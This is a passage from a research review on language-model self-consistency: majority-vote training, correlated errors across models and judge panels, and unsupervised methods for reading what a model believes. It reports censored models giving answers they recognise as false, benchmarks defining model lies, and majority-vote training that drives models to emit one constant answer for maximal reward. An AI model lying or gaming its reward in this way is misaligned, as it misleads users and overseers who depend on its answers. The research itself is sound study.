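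Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend in the raw data of Hägele and colleagues. They wrote 175 clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, and asked models including Anthropic's Fable each one 20 times. The commercial models took the equivalent of 1.06 different positions per question. The paper's measure is deliberately lenient and does not check whether the positions are correct. If a model takes a single position on nearly every question, a user learns little about whether an answer is correct from seeing the samples agree, unless the model's errors fall among the few questions where its samples differ.

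### Training a model to agree with itself

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), majority voting made a Qwen model less likely to answer correctly on 56.6% of 198 GPQA questions. Average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9%, because a few large gains outweighed many losses. Voting doesn't change the model, but some researchers now use the votes to train it.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples 64 answers to a question from a model and treats the most common one as correct. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded answers more probable. Although nobody supplied the right answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

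This worked even though the majority answer was right only 37% of the time at the start, because 92% of the rewards were still correct. Suppose the right answer is 204 but the most common answer is 72. Samples with the answer 15, 90 or 310 correctly get no reward. Only samples with the answer 72 or 204 get the wrong reward. At the start, the most common answer made up 16.6% of the samples, so few of them were wrongly rewarded. If 80% of the samples had given 72, at least 80% of the rewards would have been wrong. Like Lewis's argument about witnesses, the method depends on errors being spread across many different answers.

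The training strengthens errors where they are concentrated. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual mathematics problems through this training in three small models. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Most of the improvement came from the models answering more reliably on problems they could already solve. Llama 3.2 3B suffered most, getting worse on more than half of one set of problems even as its overall score rose. A stronger model, Qwen3-4B, got worse on only 0.8% of the same problems. On the problems that Llama ended up failing or doing worse on, the right answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none in the last third of training.

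With longer training, agreement can rise while accuracy collapses. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes for 17,398 competition problems. At first, its accuracy on other problems rose about as fast as when it was trained on the true answers. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the reward for agreement jumped. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

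*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar collapse in a smaller Qwen model, which learned to answer 0 to science questions. Asked how much sucrose to dissolve in a given amount of water, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward because all its samples agreed. Their complete agreement did not even show which answer the model had worked out.

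The reward encourages this outcome because a model that always gives the same answer receives the maximum. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under a reward of this type, the probability of the model's most common answer approaches 1 whether or not it is right. Training on true answers also increases agreement, but *From the Inside Out* (2026) shows that agreement rises much faster when training uses majority votes, without a matching gain in accuracy.

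Training that rewards agreement can make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose that, before this training, a model's samples all agree on 80% of the questions it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. Unanimity is then four times as likely when the model is right as when it is wrong, a likelihood ratio of 4. The training pushes both percentages towards 100, so the ratio falls towards 1, at which point agreement is no longer evidence.

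Drawing more samples for each vote would not prevent this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in the votes. One is chance variation from drawing a limited number of samples, which shrinks as the number grows. The other is the model's bias toward a wrong answer, which in general nobody can identify without outside information.

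Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse. They kept the original model's majority answers fixed throughout training, or trained only on the easiest third of the problems. They could also stop training early, and they needed known answers to only 1% of the problems to tell when accuracy had peaked.

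## Different models that agree on the same falsehood

Samples from one model share its biases, so a user might put the same question to a model from another company. Naser's audit gives some reason to do this, since 95.6% of the titles that three or more models supplied matched a real work. But models from different companies can also invent the same answer to a question that has no correct one.

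### Questions about invented things

In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked one model to make up a concept in a subject such as physics or law. The model then wrote a multiple-choice question about the concept, as if it were real, and marked one of the four options as correct. In a new session, a second model answered the question with the options shuffled. One question, from a variant about made-up stories, asks what message Sarah found in an antique locket. The options are map coordinates, an old photograph, a secret code and a heartfelt apology note, and the first model marked the secret code as correct. The second model can only guess, because Sarah and the locket do not exist.

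The researchers had 13 models from four families (GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3) write 8,840 questions on 17 college subjects. The models picked the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They would reach about the same score if they knew the answer to 39% of the questions and guessed the rest. Models usually did best on questions written by themselves or by a model from the same family. The score leaves out refusals, which were common in some models, including Claude 3 Opus, which declined 56% of the questions.

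In another version, the first model wrote a paragraph explaining its concept before it wrote the question. The second model never saw the paragraph, yet the average score rose to 86%, and some pairs of models reached 96%. Most models also stopped declining to answer.

Zhou and colleagues looked for wording that could reveal the marked option. When the first model had written a paragraph, the marked option was often the longest of the four, so part of the 86% probably reflects badly written questions. Always choosing the longest option, however, could not produce so high a score. The researchers also tried to guess the answers to 340 questions themselves, using any clues they could find, and did much worse than the models.

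They then checked whether the models recognised the concepts as fiction. Models often recognised this when asked directly whether a paragraph described a real concept, but were much less likely to choose a fifth answer option, that the concept did not exist. A model may therefore be able to identify an invention and still answer questions about it.

Older models such as GPT-2 and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX scored at or just above chance. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B scored well even before instruction training. Zhou and colleagues therefore suspect that the agreement comes from pretraining text, though they could not check this because few companies publish their data. The older models' low scores are weak evidence, because models of that generation also scored close to chance on ordinary multiple-choice exams.

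### How often wrong models match

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured agreement on real exam questions, using answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
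|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Chance agreement is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options instead of four. Both baselines assume that models choose each wrong option equally often, but exam writers try to make wrong options tempting. If one wrong option attracts 70% of wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each, two unrelated models that both answer wrongly will choose the same option 53.5% of the time. Much of the agreement above chance could therefore come from how the questions are written. A user who relies on agreement could still be misled, because a tempting wrong option can lead unrelated models to the same error.

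Tempting options cannot easily explain why some pairs of models match more than others. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the match rate and a shared base architecture added 7.6. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often, while a shared developer added only 2.2 points. People who want a second opinion are likely to choose an accurate model, but accurate models are the most likely to share their remaining errors, possibly because they mostly miss questions that are very hard or have a faulty answer key.

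Ding used a stricter baseline that accounts for each model's preference for certain option letters. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both missed a science question, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, depending on the Claude model, compared with an expected 27% to 38%. Each comparison covers only 12 to 15 questions.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, report an even higher figure. They gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers don't give the level expected by chance, which depends on how they calculated the average. If they measured how often pairs of failing models agreed, random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. If they measured the share of failing models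 that chose the most popular wrong option, it would give 67% when two models fail and 63% when three do.

Some of these shared errors came from the test. Two of the ten hardest questions were about an official resolution that the models had not received, and another was about a court ruling that was probably too recent for their training data. The models also shared a tendency to avoid options such as "both" and "none of the above", which has little to do with Colombian law.

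A majority vote among the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions. That was better than 11 of the 15 models, but worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was right on 90.5%. Voting can therefore help a user who doesn't know in advance which model is best, so Manrique and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it does not help. But it helped much less than it would have if the models' errors were independent. The models averaged 74.6%, and a majority of 15 independent voters with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time.

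### How many independent voters a panel is worth

A standard formula from survey statistics expresses this loss as a number of voters. Suppose that *n* models each make an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two models have correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right]$$

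The average of *m* independent models would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent voters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

If *r* is 0, every model counts in full, and if *r* is 1, the whole panel counts as one model. As more models with the same correlation are added, the effective number approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it. Dietrich and List find a similar limit for juries whose members have all seen the same evidence.

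In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) applied this idea to forecasts by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions that the forecasting site Metaculus had already settled. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent forecasters. Spiro gives about 1.3, but that is the limit for an unlimited number of such models.

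The correlation between the three models' errors does not establish Spiro's conclusion that they are in effect "a single oracle with noise", because every model's error is measured against the same outcome. Suppose that half of all events happen, and that two forecasters choose numbers at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their forecasts are unrelated, but the correlation between their errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, because both forecasts are usually too low when an event happens and too high when it does not. A better sign of shared bias is that all three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

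Agreement on a falsehood is easier to identify in panels of models that judge other models' work, because each verdict is either right or wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and treated the majority answer from 100 people as correct. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied a panel of ten judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes 21 judges for e-commerce data. Some of these judges were models from the same family or used different prompts.

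| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number | Limit for a larger panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

In the *SynthAVE* panel, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlations among the most accurate judges, even across providers, which agrees with the Helm results.

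When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when unanimous. Human annotators are not fully independent on such questions either, but Kohli's corresponding figures for them ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three sets of questions.

### Failing together and giving the same answer

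Unanimity still has some value even with an effective number of about two. The correlation shows whether models fail on the same questions, but a user who sees two matching answers needs to know how often failing models also give the same wrong answer. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but they gave the same wrong label on only about 29 of these, even though there were just two wrong labels to choose from. *HalluScore* (2026) reports that two large Qwen models tended to hallucinate on the same questions, with an overlap of 69.8%, but they may have invented different things.

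The difference matters most when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose that two models each answer 75% of questions correctly, and that the second fails on half of the questions that the first gets wrong. The correlation between their errors is then 1/3, and they are worth 1.5 independent voters. When the first model is right, the second agrees with it 83% of the time. When the first is wrong, the second agrees only if it is also wrong and gives the same wrong answer:

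| Chance that two wrong models give the same answer | Likelihood ratio of a match | Probability that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, as on Helm | 2.8 | 0.89 |
| 33%, random choice among three wrong options | 5.0 | 0.94 |
| 5%, an open question with scattered errors | 33 | 0.99 |

The effective number is 1.5 in every row, but a match is about twelve times as informative in the last row as in the first. This is one reason the exam results look so much worse than Naser's results for references. Each exam question on Colombian law has only three wrong options, but a model that cannot recall a reference can combine authors, titles and years in countless ways.

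The 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found on open questions can't be compared directly with the 60% on Helm, because the first figure also counts questions that the second model answered correctly.

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) gave the same problems to four models from different families (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5). The models' most common answer was right about as often on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition (43.3%) as on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with up to ten options per question (45.8%). All four models agreed on a wrong answer for 14.3% of the 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions but for none of the 30 AIME problems, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. If the true rate on AIME were also 14.3%, the chance of seeing none in 30 problems would be only about 1%.

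Faulty marking may have inflated the MMLU-Pro figure. On the GPQA science test, Liu's panel scored only 36.9%, although Ding measured 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone on a subset of the questions. Liu also found that two of the panel's six unanimous "errors" on GPQA were correct answers in an unexpected format.

Liu's model of a panel makes the role of scattered errors explicit. Let *p* be the chance that each model answers a given problem correctly, which varies from problem to problem. Let *s* be the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the one wrong answer that attracts the others. For a panel of *M* models,

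$$P(\text{all agree on the same wrong answer}) = s^M \times E\left[(1-p)^M\right]$$

The first factor is the chance that the models give the same answer when they all fail, and the second is the chance that they all fail. With four models, the first factor is 0.66 if *s* is 0.9 and 0.008 if *s* is 0.3.

*s* is not always low on open questions. On the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench, all four models agreed on a wrong answer 4.0% of the time. On a GPQA question about how many revolutions a particle makes in a type of accelerator, all four answered 2,500, but the answer key has 3,536. Liu attributes this to a shared assumption in how the models set up the problem, since arithmetic slips would have led to different numbers.

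In Liu's experiments, the average correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for models of one family and 0.47 for models from different families. By the formula above, four samples from one model are equivalent to about 1.3 independent voters, and four models from different families to about 1.7. By this measure, agreement from a second model is only modestly better evidence than agreement from a second sample.

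### One popular answer among many possible ones

Creative writing requests have no right answer and allow almost unlimited responses, so they show how far models converge when the question does little to restrict them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They converted every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale with a maximum of 1.

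Among the 25 models studied most closely, the average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two Qwen models both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two responses to the same request share a topic, and usually a length and tone, even if their ideas differ. In the original data, pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, which the critics treat as the original study's main threshold for convergence. Pairs in the original study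 passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a usable set of human responses for comparison.

For fabricated references, a count of ideas is more useful than a similarity score. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label what each response compared time to. The label was a river for 80.5% of 750 responses from 15 recent models, and for 90.2% of 2,150 responses from 43 models in the original study. At 80.5%, two random responses would both use the river about 65% of the time. Lewis assumes that the possible false stories are equally likely, but here the number of possible metaphors is almost useless for estimating the chance of a match. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics the critics tested, so other topics should produce fewer matches.

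A request for a reference could fall anywhere between these extremes. If the topic has one famous textbook, several models may attach its authors to the same invented title, just as the models compare time to a river. If the topic has hundreds of little-known papers, the models will probably invent different references. Both patterns appeared in Churilov's test, where a few invented package names came from all five models but most did not.

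### Why models converge

The most obvious common cause is training text. Companies train their models on much of the same public web text, so the models learn from the same textbooks and pick up the same popular mistakes. Spiro found some support for this in human forecasts. People overestimated the likelihood of events most in roughly the same subjects as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87, though the comparison covers only five subjects and just misses statistical significance. The forecasts were made before ChatGPT's release, so people could not have learned the pattern from ChatGPT, and the models more likely learned it from human writing.

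Companies also train their models in similar ways after pretraining, rewarding responses that people rate highly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes and that instruction-tuning strengthens the trend. This later training cannot fully explain the agreement, because the base models that Zhou and colleagues tested agreed about invented concepts without it.

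In the Colombian study, the models that answered most alike had similar ability and often came from different companies. Manrique and colleagues take this as evidence that ability matters more than shared training. But their measure counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, and two models that each answer nearly 90% of questions correctly must agree on most of them.

A third possibility is that a false answer passes from one company's model to another's through training data. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, and public web pages now contain a great deal of such text. Jiang and colleagues suggest this and shared data sources as possible causes of the similarities they found, but they could not test either explanation because companies keep their training data private.

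Two models with different names may also be closely related. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra-X-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the roughly 3,100 Helm questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Checking one model's answer against the other's would have shown almost nothing about whether it was correct.

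## Using consistency to find out what a model believes

Asking a second model can show whether the first is alone in a falsehood, but not whether either of them believes it. Suppose that a model names the same two authors for a non-existent book in ten sessions. This could have any of three causes:

- The model learned from its training text that these people wrote the book, so it holds a false belief.
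- The model has no view about the book, and one pair of names is far more probable than any other.
- The model represents the book as invented but names the authors anyway, because its training favoured that kind of answer.

Only the last of these is a lie. A model with no view is not lying when it guesses, but it is not being honest either, because it does not believe its answer.

Repeated sampling cannot separate the causes, because a model can give the answer the same high probability whether it is mistaken, guessing or lying.

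### Falsehoods that a model can recognise

To show that a model is lying, researchers have to show that it knows its answer is false. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found a natural case in models that Chinese developers train to censor political topics. Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but they occasionally answer correctly. When asked to classify their own answers as true or false, the models did almost as well as an uncensored model. The researchers chose questions that Qwen3-32B answered badly, so the results do not show how common such falsehoods are.

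Even this study relied partly on agreement to establish the facts. The researchers drew 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini and kept only the facts that appeared at least three times. They also had a model from another company verify each fact.

An occasional right answer is weak evidence of knowledge by itself. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) treats knowledge as accessible if the model answers correctly under at least one tested condition. But a model that guessed at random on ten wordings of a four-option question would be right at least once 94% of the time. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) is stricter and counts a model as knowing an answer only if the model gives it consistently over repeated samples. It then finds prompts under which the same model is confidently wrong, so a model's samples can agree on a falsehood under one prompt and on the truth under another.

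*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pressures it to lie, provided that this answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. A lie is a statement that contradicts that belief. This definition works well when the pressure comes from the prompt, but less well for Qwen3, whose training pressures it to give false answers even to neutral questions. Unless its answers to related questions contradicted them, the definition would count these censored answers as Qwen3's beliefs.

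### A statement and its negation

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find what a model believes without relying on its answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, searches the model's hidden states for a feature that behaves like truth, in that it takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. The method can be trained without correct answers, which matters if people want to use it on questions they cannot answer themselves.

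The method starts with a set of yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?". For each question, the researchers write one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No", and record the model's hidden state after it reads each text. The two states differ because the last word differs, and also because one text is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the last word, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and do the same for "No". A probe then turns each adjusted state φ̃(*x*) into a probability that the text is true:

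$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{\top}\tilde\phi(x) + b)$$

Here θ is a direction in the space of hidden states, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers choose θ and *b* to minimise a loss over all *n* questions, where *x*⁺ is the "Yes" text and *x*⁻ the "No" text:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1-p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big)$$

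The squared difference is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The other term rewards confidence, because without it the probe could give every text a probability of 0.5.

| *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

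The loss cannot show which end of the direction means "true", because swapping the two ends leaves it unchanged. When Burns and colleagues scored the method, they tried each end as "true" and used whichever was more accurate.

Their case for the method resembles Lewis's argument about witnesses. They reason that truth has a special structure that few other features of a model's hidden states are likely to share, so a direction that fits this structure probably tracks truth.

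Averaged over ten sets of questions and five models, the method was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their bias towards one of the answers. The method's accuracy varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt as the accuracy of direct questioning did. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%.

Burns and colleagues then tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions that had wrong answers. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search barely changed, going from 82.1% to 83.8%. This could mean that UnifiedQA still represented the right answers internally when it gave wrong ones, but Burns and colleagues noticed that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from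 the unusual prompt rather than the wrong answers. They did not test the method on models that actively lie, because they knew of no suitable test.

One of their own comparisons casts doubt on the role of consistency. They took the difference between the two hidden states for each question and used principal component analysis to find the direction in which these differences varied most. This method doesn't use consistency, but it was right 70.1% of the time.

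### Other features that fit just as well

Sebastian Farquhar, who later led the work on semantic entropy, examined the method with a different group. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth is not special in the way the argument requires. Take any feature *h* that is either 1 or 0 for each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

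$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

The two probabilities always add up to one, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to each question is simply *h*. Twenty questions can be divided into "yes" and "no" in more than a million ways, and every one of them fits perfectly. A second theorem shows that any probe, even an imperfect one, has a counterpart with the same loss that gives any chosen set of answers. (This theorem uses a slightly corrected version of the loss.)

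The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that the method will find them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe reading a single direction cannot express every feature. The feature the method finds depends on which features stand out in the hidden states, so they ran experiments to identify which ones do.

In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative. For probes trained on the hidden states of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

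Nobody would add such words to a real prompt, so the researchers also tried a more natural distraction. Their prompts introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. This does not prove that Chinchilla represented what Alice believed because, as the researchers point out, a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one in Alice's opinion. A match is also the most likely continuation, since the prompt says that everyone copies her.

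In a subtler version, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion on the question. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and earlier examples showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. When the topic was a company, almost half of the probes matched Alice's answers, while the rest gave the correct topic. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so the method itself did not favour the correct topic. The other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate in this version.

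Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated consistency conditions to have the same problem. Text on the internet expresses the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, and a model that predicts such text well probably represents those beliefs. Each set of beliefs is roughly consistent, so consistency cannot show which set, if any, is the model's own. Their prediction is speculative, but later work gives it some support.

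### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a stronger condition. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, labels a whole set of statements as true or false. It looks for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another and that do not contradict one another. The score of a labelled set *D* is

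$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

Here *P* is the probability that the model gives to the label *y*ᵢ of statement *x*ᵢ after reading all the other statements with their labels. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum that are both labelled true, and α sets the balance between the two parts.

Checking every possible labelling would take far too long, so the method searches step by step. It starts with about eight randomly labelled statements, picks another statement, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability. It then repairs any contradictions. The method keeps the change if the score rises and usually discards it if the score falls. It can also return to earlier statements and correct their labels.

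Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on labels from people or answer keys. They also ran contrast-consistent search on the same tasks:

| Task | Trained on supplied labels | Trained on the method's labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
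| Which of two responses is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The supplied labels were correct answers for the first two tasks and crowdworkers' judgements for Alpaca. When asked directly, the Llama model often did no better than guessing on these tasks, so the TruthfulQA result suggests that the model had information about which popular beliefs are false but did not use it in its direct answers.

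The method fails when the model has no reason to think of the intended concept. Wen and colleagues created pairs of poems and decided that the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model could not know this, and the method did no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues nevertheless present mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar's objection. It rules out many arbitrary features, because a model cannot predict random labels from one another, but it does not rule out Alice's opinions, which a model can predict once it has seen a few of them.

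Later work suggests that the TruthfulQA result is also partly an artefact. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contradiction check for this task used the correct answers. For a question about the biggest city in Europe that does not host its national government, the listed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four count as false, so the check forced them to share a label. If the model correctly labelled London as false, the other three automatically got the correct label too. This cannot explain the whole result, because Wen and colleagues found that dropping the check made the labels for TruthfulQA only moderately worse.

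Shrivastava and colleagues also found that much simpler techniques came close. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between asking it directly and showing it many correct examples. The examples presumably helped the model to recognise the task, since their labels contained no information. Feeding the model's own predictions back to it as examples, with contradictions removed, closed 83% to 100% of that gap. When they tried to reproduce the original method on the Alpaca task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and someone without the correct answers would not have known when to stop.

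In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of such methods under harder conditions. They used the simple feedback technique in place of the original search, which takes a lot of compute. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods. In another test, the prompt asked whether political claims were factually correct, but nearly every method sorted them by political leaning.

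The same researchers mixed mathematics problems with statements of political values, which have no correct answer. A method that found the model's beliefs should have been confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the values, but all the methods were about equally confident about both. A confident label is therefore not evidence that the model has a view. The researchers add that these failures could go unnoticed, because people would use the methods on questions whose answers they couldn't check.

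The most coherent set of labels is not always the most accurate. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used the method of Wen and colleagues to predict how people from different countries would answer a survey. For the three groups it predicted worst, the researchers fixed four labels to match people's real answers and ran the method again. Accuracy rose, by 33% for Nigeria, while coherence fell.

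*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for both the successes and the failures. It proves that maximising coherence improves a model when the model's initial probabilities already closely approximate the process that generated the data. Lewis set a similar condition for witnesses, whose agreement can add to their credibility only if they already have some.

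### When hidden states and repeated answers differ

Researchers can also train a probe on a model's hidden states using questions with known answers, so they don't have to rely on consistency to identify the truth. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, drew 30 samples per question from small Mistral and Llama models and used such a probe to choose among them. On trivia questions that Mistral mostly got wrong but sometimes got right, choosing the sample the probe rated highest raised accuracy by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points. The hidden states contained information that favoured the right answer even though the most frequent answer was wrong.

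The probe could help only if a correct answer was among the samples. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, removed this limit by adding the correct answer to the samples. They drew 1,000 samples for each of about 1,700 questions, on subjects such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The scores can come from a probe on the model's hidden states or from its observable outputs, such as the probability it assigns to the answer. They say the model has "hidden knowledge" if the probe ranks the answers better than every measure based on outputs.

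One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012, so most samples would agree on BMW. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all four wrong candidates, although "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples. A random ranking would also put both right answers on top about one time in 15, so this example alone proves little. But across three models and four types of question, the probe always measured more knowledge than the best outside method. Its advantage averaged 40% overall, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

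For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. This knowledge is hard to use. Choosing the sample with the highest probe score raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, while a majority vote reached 22.0%.

These experiments show that a model's repeated answer can differ from the answer its hidden states favour. They are weaker evidence about what the model believes, because the probe learned from labelled examples which patterns go with correct answers, and the model itself may not use those patterns. Orgad and colleagues suggest that processes favouring likely text may override those favouring true text, but they did not test this.

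A probe that recognises wrong answers may also be detecting uncertainty. A model can represent that it is unsure of an answer without representing any other answer as true, and giving that answer would then be a guess rather than a lie. Gekhman and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing answers to the same question, because general uncertainty about the question affects all of its answers.

Probes also generalise poorly. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one kind of task and tested it on another, it rarely did better than the model's token probabilities. They conclude that models have several representations related to truth, each tied to particular skills. If so, no single direction in the hidden states would show everything a model believes.

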